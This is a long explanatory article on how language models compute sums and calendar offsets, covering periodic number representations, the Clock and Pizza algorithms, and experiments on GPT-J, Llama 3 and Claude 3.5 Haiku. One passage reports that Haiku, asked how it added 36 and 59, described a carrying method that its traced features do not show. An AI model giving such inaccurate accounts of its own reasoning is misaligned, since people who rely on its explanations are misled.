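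Small transformers trained from scratch with this code needed 6,400 examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, compared with 409,600 for those using ordinary tokens. In another comparison, the transformers using this code reached 100% accuracy on decimal addition and subtraction and 98.6% on multiplication, while a model that read numbers digit by digit reached 99.9%, 99.7% and 81.2%, respectively.

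Zhou and colleagues also varied the periods. Adding rings based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference, and rings based on 5 or 7 alone left accuracy below 5% on every task. With period 5 alone, the model confused digits such as 2 and 7. A model can therefore do without the spikes at 2 and 5 if it has clean rings based on 10. They suggest that pretrained models keep the shorter periods for robustness.

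These tests involved short numbers and models that learned little besides arithmetic. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, trained small GPT-2-style models on text and several number tasks at once, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. FoNE learned addition in this setting but struggled with multiplication and division.

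Kreitner and colleagues trace this to the code. To add two numbers, a model only has to add their angles on each ring separately. To multiply them, it must in effect recover the digits, multiply them, carry, and turn the result back into angles, because the angle on the ring with period 1,000, for example, depends on the last three digits of both numbers. So circles that make a remainder easy to read can make other operations harder. Kreitner and colleagues' own code, which gives the network the 64 bits that a computer uses to store the number, was nearly perfect on all the single-step calculations.

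A designed encoding can also include the period that models don't learn from text. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) object in *Prime Fourier Embeddings* that FoNE's rings mix the remainders for 2 and 5, and they give each prime from 3 to 59 its own set of rings. The set for 7 has rings with periods 7, 49, 343 and so on. The researchers trained small classifiers, not language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime.

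Deleting the rings for the prime used as the divisor typically cut accuracy by more than 80 percentage points, while deleting the rings for one of the other primes cut it by an average of 9 points or less. When the researchers scrambled which rings belonged to which prime, deleting any set reduced accuracy substantially. The separation therefore depended on keeping each prime's rings together. With the rings grouped this way, a network trained to compute remainders after division by 7 learns to rely mainly on the rings for 7.

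## How do models add numbers with periodic representations?

A model that represents 36 and 59 on a circle with period 10 has their last digits, and it can find the last digit of their sum by adding their angles. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm because people do much the same when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

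### The Clock algorithm

The model's activations contain each number's cosine and sine, not its angle, and adding two such points doesn't add their angles. For a period T, write w = 2π/T, so that the number a has the angle wa. School trigonometry gives the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

With period T = 10, 36 maps to the point (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 maps to (0.81, −0.59). Adding their angles gives a cosine of −0.65 − 0.35 = −1 and a sine of 0, because the sine's two terms cancel. The result, (−1, 0), is the point for 5, the last digit of 95.

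Every term multiplies a value from a by a value from b. This multiplication is the hard part for a network, because its linear layers can only add weighted inputs.

The model must then turn the new point into an answer. It can score each candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc

For any given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so a layer with fixed weights can do this step. The score is 1 if c has the same remainder as a + b, and lower otherwise. Adding the scores from several periods narrows down the answer. Here are the scores for 36 + 59 with the four periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark used for GPT-J:

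| Candidate c | 95 | 94 | 97 | 90 | 85 | 45 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.12 | 1.49 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 2 | 4 |

The correct answer, 95, scores far above near misses such as 94 and 97. The numbers 85 and 105 score closer to 95 because they match it on three rings and nearly match it on the fourth. The number 195 ties with 95 because all four periods divide 100. Two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198, so the model needs something besides these rings to rule out 195, such as the linear part of its number representation.

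### Small networks that learn the Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first described the algorithm in a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and memorized them quickly, but it began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

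The trained network used five waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns over the 113 numbers. Because 113 is prime, each wave gives every number a different position, so one wave would be enough in principle. But with one wave, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise would reverse them. If the five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

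The evidence that the network works this way is unusually complete. Its output layer uses essentially ten directions from the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each wave. The cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained more than 90% of the variance along each direction. Removing the five waves reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with a fitted sum of the five cosines, the test loss (the error on unseen pairs) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The waves formed gradually during training, and accuracy jumped suddenly later, when the network lost its memorized answers.

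The same method can handle multiplication if the numbers are in a different order. For remainders after division by 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so multiplying these numbers amounts to adding exponents around a cycle of six. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1, and 2 · 4 = 8 does leave remainder 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers trained on this kind of multiplication learn this method. Earlier analyses had found power at every frequency and concluded that the method was less interpretable, but they had taken the Fourier transform with the numbers in counting order. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain. A spectrum without spikes may therefore only mean that the researcher put the numbers in an order the network doesn't use.

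### The Pizza algorithm

A network can have circular embeddings and answer correctly without using the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A standard transformer used the Clock, and its attention did the multiplication. A transformer whose attention weighted all tokens equally also learned circles and answered correctly, but it used a different method.

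Without that multiplication, the network has to start from the average of the two points on the ring:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

E(a) is the point for a. The direction on the right depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center. The network only has to find out which line it is on, much like finding the slice of a pizza on which a piece of topping lies. Taking absolute values is enough for this, and neurons do that easily. The score for an answer c becomes

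|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor weakens the signal as a and b approach opposite sides of the ring. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center. This ring therefore can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10, and the network needs other rings.

With the embeddings reduced to a single circle, this formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of the network without normal attention, while the Clock formula explained 75%. That network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. The standard transformer got 100% right with three.

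Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Circular embeddings appeared in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Networks also differ in how many frequencies they use. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer networks without attention use all the available frequencies, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

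### Size and remainder in GPT-2 XL

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so 15 + 93 is 108, not 8 as it would be modulo 100. A model that adds with periodic representations therefore has to work out the size of the answer as well as its last digits.

Zhou and colleagues found different waves for the two tasks in GPT-2 XL. They trained the model further on about 27,000 sums of numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. Then they applied its output layer to the activations at intermediate layers to get an answer from each. Between layers 20 and 30 of the model's 48, the answers were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

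Individual layers raised the scores, or logits, of possible answers at regular intervals. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 raised those of numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. The five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to identify 108 as the answer.

To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of what the layers write. They counted a wave as short if its period was about 10 or less, and as long otherwise. The table gives accuracy on the sums after each removal:

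| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

As expected, without long waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right, but its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. The long waves therefore give the approximate size of the answer, and the short ones determine the remainder. In a further test, keeping only the wave with period 2 gave the right parity 99.6% of the time. Keeping only the wave with period 520 gave the exact answer less than 4% of the time, with the guesses spread in a bell shape around it.

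Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and attention mainly does the modular part. The last column makes the conclusion about attention less certain. Removing short waves from the MLPs costs less than 2 points when attention is intact, but 51 points when attention has lost them too, so the MLPs can do much of the modular part when attention can't. The filters also can't show where the model calculates a remainder, because an attention head may copy one that an earlier MLP calculated.

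GPT-2 XL trained on the same sums from random weights lacked the spikes found in pretrained embeddings, and its logits showed no periodic pattern either. All its answers were within 2 of the correct one, as one would expect from a model that computes the approximate size of the sum but not its remainder. The smaller GPT-2 learned the sums perfectly when given pretrained number embeddings, but that experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the model used periodic representations to add.

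Models without extra training on sums also show the pattern. GPT-J and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had the same short waves in their layer outputs when the prompt contained four worked examples. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%. The figure was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for Google's PaLM 2. The researchers couldn't inspect these last three models, and the errors alone are weak evidence for waves, because forgetting a carry in column addition also gives an answer off by 10 or 100.

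### Where GPT-J does the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through GPT-J, which has 28 layers and had no special training on sums. They propose this sequence:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices, each at its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, "=".
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b from them.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the score of the answer.

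The main evidence comes from fitting a helix for the sum to the activation at the "=". The fit uses the nine-term formula with a + b as the number. In some layers, patching this fit into the model restored the answer better than 27 principal components did.

Two measurements for each component help separate building the answer from writing it to the output. The total effect is how much patching the component pushes the model toward the right answer. The direct effect is the part of this that reaches the output without passing through any other component. For the MLPs in layers 14 to 18, most of the effect was indirect, so later layers must use their outputs. From layer 19 on, more of the effect was direct.

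Patching only 17 of the 448 attention heads restored 80% of the effect of patching all of them. In a set of 20 heads, eleven carried the operands to the last token, and five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, moved the finished sum from earlier MLPs to the output. Only the other four might have helped to compute the sum. This differs from the account of GPT-2 XL, in which attention does the modular part of the addition. The two accounts may be compatible, because the five late heads write the remainder of the sum to the output without having computed it, and a filter on attention outputs would affect that remainder.

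Kantamneni and Tegmark then studied single neurons, the units inside an MLP. GPT-J could solve 80% of the test prompts with only about 1% of its neurons (4,587) active and the others fixed at their average. They modeled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance. Neurons before layer 19 depended mostly on a and b, and later ones on a + b.

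They could not isolate the calculation in the middle. They suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the trigonometric identities above, but didn't find the products that these identities require. This is a serious gap, because the Pizza algorithm also starts with rings for a and b and ends with a ring for a + b. The evidence for GPT-J therefore doesn't fully justify the name "Clock".

A test like the one on small networks could help show whether GPT-J uses a Pizza or a Clock. The sums 12 + 17 and 10 + 19 both equal 29, but on the T = 10 ring, 12 and 17 are opposite each other, while 10 and 19 are neighbors. If GPT-J uses a Pizza on this ring, the ring's support for 29 should be close to zero for 12 + 17 and almost at full strength for 10 + 19. A Clock would give about the same support in both cases.

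GPT-J's wrong answers are mostly off by exactly 10, and usually too low. Their analysis suggests that these errors arise in the readout step. Sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more weren't overrepresented among the errors, so forgotten carries don't seem to explain them. The strongest wave in the final logits usually has period 10, so answers 10 too high or too low score almost as well as the right one, as 85 and 105 do in the table for 36 + 59. GPT-J's logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which favors the answer that is 10 too low.

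The helix for a + b also fitted the last token in Pythia-6.9B and, less well, in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama is the most accurate of the three models at addition (98%, against 80.5% for GPT-J). Kantamneni and Tegmark think it may use additional methods, possibly because its MLPs are different and multiply two transformed copies of their input. It isn't obvious why such MLPs would make the helix fit worse, since the Clock needs multiplication.

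### A bag of heuristics in Llama 3

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a very different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic using many neurons that each apply a simple rule, rather than by following a general algorithm or memorizing the answers. In their account, the right answer is the one that gets the most combined support from these neurons. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

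As in GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. A linear probe could not read the answer from the last token until layer 16 of 32. From that layer on, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four basic operations. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for an operation were important only for that operation.

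One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules concern whether an operand is even or lies in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues listed the prompts on which each neuron contributed most to the right answer, and assigned the neuron a rule if the list overlapped at least 60% with the prompts the rule covers. They could assign a rule to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons per operation.

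They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. The drop is partial because several other rules support each answer. When they switched off neurons from all the rules that apply to a given prompt, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

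Their comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers fits the idea of a bag of rules less well. The prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, although the idea might lead us to expect that too few rules covered them. Those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier results for GPT-2 XL but consider them part of a larger mechanism. They also acknowledge that people defined the rule types by looking at plots, so the classification can include only patterns that people recognize.

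### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using units called features, which resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model computed the answer.

Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding such a pair, which supports answers ending in 5. On another, features for rough sizes, such as about 36 and about 60, activate a feature for a sum near 92. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. GPT-2 XL also uses one path for size and another for the remainder.

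The researchers checked the paths by reversing the sign of chosen features. When they reversed the "ends in 6" feature, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have been 92, so they caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path.

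The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. It is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in citations of a journal founded around 1960, where volume 36 was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. So Haiku uses this feature for addition in general, and it is not a memorized response to one kind of prompt.

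However, when asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, a procedure that does not appear in the traced features.

Haiku's pair features also bear on the step that was missing in GPT-J. Suppose a unit adds up one contribution from a and one from b, and is active if the total is above zero. Write its total as s(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). Then

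s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Therefore, no single unit of this kind can detect that a sum is 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which is a set of products in the Clock and a table of digit pairs in Haiku. The researchers compare this table to the addition table that children memorize.

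### One mechanism at two levels?

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to a neuron, which varies smoothly, while Nikankin and colleagues classified its output, which is cut off below a threshold. For example, a neuron might receive the input cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and respond only when it exceeds 0.9. The input is a wave with period 10, but the output follows a rule, because the neuron is active only when the sum ends in 5 (for sums ending in 4 or 6, the input is only 0.81). Similarly, the rule "the operand is even" corresponds to a wave with period 2.

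Some rules are harder to express as a wave. A wave with period 100 that peaks between 150 and 180 also peaks between 50 and 80, so the model would need its representation of size to tell the two ranges apart. The Anthropic researchers found some features in Haiku that they can't describe as waves, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. GPT-J may also have neurons that waves don't describe, since the fitted waves kept only 75% of the performance.

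These accounts mostly describe one mechanism at two levels. One level is the rings and line that store the numbers, and the other is the rule-like neurons that read and combine them. The accounts still differ on how the model computes a + b from a and b. Trigonometric products would apply one formula to every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules or a table would cover the pairs piece by piece. In Llama 3 8B, some neurons stayed inactive on prompts that their rule should have covered. That favors the piecemeal account for this model, although Feucht and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B reuses addition neurons across different kinds of sum, which suggests that its parts are at least fairly general.

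The method used on the weekday circle could test whether a model adds with a Clock or a table of digit pairs. If a researcher moves the representation of 36 in small steps toward 37 on its ring, a Clock should move the representation of the sum just as smoothly from 5 to 6 on its own ring. A table should keep it near 5 for a while and then switch it to 6. The researcher would have to measure this in the layers that compute the sum, because the output has to be a whole number either way.

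### When each digit is a token

These experiments on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 all used numbers that fit into one token, so the model had to produce the whole answer at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B, which has one token per digit, must also combine the digits of each number and so can't use quite the same method. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for such models, because the addition methods people learn depend on separate digits.

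The main difficulty is the carry. A model that writes its answer digit by digit starts the sum of 36 and 59 with a 9, so it must already have determined that 6 + 9 is at least 10. A ring with period T = 10 can't provide this information, because it places both 6 + 9 and 2 + 3 at 180 degrees and doesn't record the number of full turns. That number is the carry, so the model has to get it from somewhere else, such as the size of the two digits.

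*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied this kind of addition in a one-layer transformer trained only to add long numbers. The model divided the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different methods for different positions. Qwen3-4B, a full language model, also tracks the carry for each column, since its activations separate by carry within each of the next-digit clusters that Wen and colleagues found.

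## How do models work out which month is six months after August?

Adding months wraps around after December, so a model that represents the months on a circle could do it by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm. If January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240, and half a turn further is February, at 60. This method needs no tens digit and no special step for passing December. Llama 3.1 8B does represent the months on a circle, but it seems to treat August as 8, add 6 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and then convert 14 to February.

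### Calendar questions for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues asked models for the day one to seven days after a given weekday, with prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", and for the month one to twelve months after a given month. They counted an answer as right if the correct day or month had a higher logit than all the other days or months, even if an unrelated token scored higher.

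| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than guessing on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) =", which put the same problem in mathematical notation. They therefore don't answer calendar questions with a general method for computing remainders.

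The wrong answers differ between the models. Of Mistral's errors, 13 of 18 wrong weekdays were a day too early, and 17 of 19 wrong months were a month too early. It also got all seven questions about "seven days from" a weekday wrong, although the answer is the day in the question. Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong weekdays were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and were usually far from the right answer. This looks more like a preference for certain words than a slightly wrong angle.

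### Writing a different day into the circle

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the token that names the day or month. They first fitted a circular probe to the top five principal components of the activations there. For a question about Monday, they could then write in the point for another day, such as Friday:

new activation = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (c(Friday) − P W x̄)

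Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts of the task, W reduces an activation to its five components, and P is the probe. Wᵀ and P⁺ map points in the plane of the circle back to the full activation. The target c(Friday) is the ideal point for Friday on a circle with period 7, not one taken from a real prompt about Friday. The edit sets everything outside the plane to its average value, because other parts of the activation may also identify Monday and would keep pushing the model toward the old answer.

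The researchers tried each of the six other days for each of the 49 weekday prompts, which made 294 edits, and each of the 11 other months for each of the 144 month prompts, which made 1,584. After each edit, they measured the difference between the logits of the old and new answers. They compared the results with copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new day or month, and with copying only its top five components.

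In the early layers of both models, editing the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, and usually better than copying the five components. The match was closest for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

Editing activations in the plane of the ring that the sparse autoencoder had revealed in layer 8 of Mistral 7B also shifted the model toward the new answer, which led the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circular probe. When the researchers applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the autoencoder's version still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. So in layer 8, the ring seen in the plot is nearly the same as the one that influences the answer.

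These edits show that a position on the circle is enough to determine which day the model treats as the one in the question. They don't show how later layers use that position. A layer could rotate the position by the number of days to add, or it could use the position only to identify the day and then calculate the answer in some other way. The edits would affect the model's answer in both cases.

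### A ring for the answer

Engels and colleagues also looked for a ring representing the answer at the final token, where the models produce it. They found none in the top two principal components, because the day in the question and the number of days to add dominate the activation there. They then fitted a regression that gives each day and each number its own vector, and subtracted its predictions from the activation. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the remainder formed a very clear ring ordered by the answer. This ring accounted for a growing share of the activation between layers 17 and 29.

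They took this as a hint that the late MLPs use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm on the calendar circle. This is weak evidence, because a model about to name a day may arrange the candidate days in a ring regardless of how it computed the answer. Even the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B form a ring when it answers weekday questions.

### Where Llama 3.1 8B does the sum

Feucht and colleagues tested the turning hypothesis directly in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The number to add went up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. They also gave the model plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

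Their main tool was distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions in an activation that holds one particular piece of information, such as the month in the question. The researchers choose a layer, a token and a number of directions k, and start with arbitrary directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. They then take pairs of prompts and swap only the part of the activation that lies along these directions:

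h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the activation in the original prompt and h_c the one from the other prompt. An optimizer adjusts R, while the model stays fixed, until the swap changes the answer as it should. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the other for six months after October. The right answer after the swap depends on what the directions are supposed to hold:

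| What the swap should carry over | The question becomes | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The month in the question | Two months after October | December |
| The number to add | Six months after April | October |
| The answer | Six months after October | April |

The researchers searched separately for each kind of question and each layer, before and after the MLP. They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts that the model could answer, and measured success on 512 others.

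For all four kinds of question, the tests pointed to the MLP in layer 18 of the model's 32 layers. At the final token just before this MLP, swapping the month worked in 93% of test cases and swapping the number of months worked in 98%. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the month alone dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked in 85% of cases. For weekdays, swapping the day or the number of days before the MLP worked in 99% of cases, and swapping the answer after it worked in 98%. The layer 18 MLP therefore combines the month and the number. Plain sums fit this pattern less well. Swapping the answer after the MLP worked in 97% of cases, but swapping the two numbers before it worked in only 62% and 64%, so the model may have begun to combine them earlier.

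If Llama 3.1 8B found the answer by rotating along the month circle, that circle should be present at the final token when the MLP computes the sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this by fitting circular probes, as Engels and colleagues had. They found the circle across many layers at the token that names the month or day. At the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP had computed the sum.

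This absence alone isn't conclusive, because the probes could have missed a ring in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used only the top five principal components, and in Mistral 7B the ring for the answer appeared only after the regression removed the other contents of the activation. The contents of the sum are more convincing evidence.

### Moving a sum between August and arithmetic

A circle with period 12 puts 2, 14 and 26 at the same point, because all three stand for February, while an ordinary sum keeps them distinct. Feucht and colleagues could test whether Llama 3.1 8B represents the result as a point on this circle or as an ordinary sum after layer 18 by moving the result from one kind of question to another.

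Researchers ran the model on sums such as "6+8=" and patched its internal representation of the result into month questions. If the model computes the same kind of number when it answers month questions, patching in 14 should make it answer February, whatever the question was. In layer 18, patches from sums produced the expected month, day or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, that was about as often as the model answers questions of the same size correctly without patching. The model converted the patched number to a month instead of outputting "14".

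In the opposite direction, patching the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14. Results that stand for the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March or 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers. A position on the month circle could not have produced these answers, because it doesn't record how many times the count has passed December. The patches gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never raised the probability of a month name.

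This figure includes an odd error, in which patching in the result of "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 the more likely of the two. The number rings can't distinguish 14 from 114, just as they couldn't distinguish 95 from 195 in the example of the Clock algorithm. Feucht and colleagues tentatively explain the error by suggesting that the model doesn't record a hundreds digit for calendar sums because they never reach 100.

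The searches for directions had used pairs of prompts from one kind of question at a time. That training did not optimize for numbers from addition problems to work in month questions, so the transfer is unlikely to be just an artifact of the method.

### The angles of 14

The number reaches layer 18 as positions on several rings, and the MLP works out the sum on each ring separately. For six months after August, the angles are:

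| Period | Six | August, as 8 | Angles added | Position of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 252° |

The periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit of the sum. A sum that ends in 4 could be 4, 14 or 24, which stand for April, February and December. The ring with period 20 separates 14, at 252 degrees, from 4 and 24, which are both at 72 degrees. It is less clear how the model keeps track of the tens digit in month questions, since the directions that held the answers overlapped strongly only with the rings for periods up to 10.

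To test whether the rings affect the model's answers, Feucht and colleagues steered the model on calendar questions using circular probes fitted only on plain sums. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so moving the rings to the angles for 6 should change the answer to June. They used periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and added 20 and 50 for months and hours.

Averaged over all prompts, steering shifted the probability to the intended month, day or hour, but results for single prompts were much noisier. Steering worked for most targets when the prompt asked for seven months after January, but largely failed when it asked for three. The researchers also had to enlarge the rings to ten times their natural radius. Levy and Geva had needed an even larger factor to edit digits in Llama 3 8B. In a footnote to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's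 plain-language account of the work, the researchers accept that this leaves their explanation incomplete.

Patching is better evidence than steering that the model uses ordinary sums, because the patched activations came from the model itself at their natural size, though the main text of that account treats steering as the proof that the model uses the rings. Steering also shows that the periodic part of those activations has some influence, which the probes alone could not establish.

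### Twenty-eight neurons

In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the activation and writes the product along a fixed direction:

output = SiLU(g · h) · (u · h) · d

The vectors g and u determine what the neuron reads from the activation h, SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses most negative values, and d is the direction in which the neuron writes. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each layer 18 neuron's d lies within the directions they had found for the answer. With a cutoff of 0.4, which they picked by eye, they got 28 neurons for plain sums, or 0.2% of the layer. These 28 included all 16 neurons for months, all 15 for weekdays and 25 of the 26 for hours.

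They then set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. The table shows the share of correct answers for one cycle of each calendar question and for sums of numbers up to 100.

| Question | Unchanged | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
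| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution, but accuracy without them stayed well above chance, so other parts of the model can also produce the answer. Reversing the sign of the neurons lowered accuracy more than switching them off did, to 3% on plain sums. With only the 28 active, most of the additional errors on plain sums involved two large numbers, so the cutoff may have missed neurons that handle long periods.

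The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the ring with the same period. A neuron with period 5, for example, responds to every fifth sum. One neuron with period 10 has the same pattern for "seven months after June", seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00, so the model is already treating June as a 6 at this neuron.

The model represents the sum across several neurons rather than in any single one. On the ring with period 5, each neuron shifts the activation in its own fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the question. Six of these shifts add up to a vector that points roughly at the angle of the correct sum.

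On the calendar questions, many neurons combine the two inputs by multiplying a reading of one by a reading of the other. In one neuron with period 5, the g reading responds when the hour in the question is a multiple of five, and the u reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons do this on the hour questions. Kantamneni and Tegmark had looked for such products in GPT-J and did not find them. The Clock algorithm requires these products, but a neuron that responds to one class of hours and one class of numbers could equally be an entry in a table of pairs. In plain sums, the readings of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

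Two of the neurons deal only with parity. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. They push the activation in opposite directions along the ring with period 2. When the researchers switched off only these two neurons, the model gave less probability to the correct month and more to the months next to it. The parity neurons therefore help the model distinguish 14 from 13 and 15, or February from January and March, which are close together on the longer rings.

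Goodfire's explanation for the shared neurons is that a model has a limited number of parameters, so training favors reusing neurons that already add numbers over developing separate ones for months. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Which number is Monday?

Months have an obvious numbering, and Llama 3.1 8B appears to use it. Weekdays have no obvious numbering because some calendars start on Sunday and others on Monday. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into plain sums, the results were four higher than they would be if Monday were 1, as though Monday were 5. Consistent with this, the vector the model uses to score "Tuesday" as an output is most similar to the one for 16, and the vector for "Wednesday" is most similar to the one for 17.

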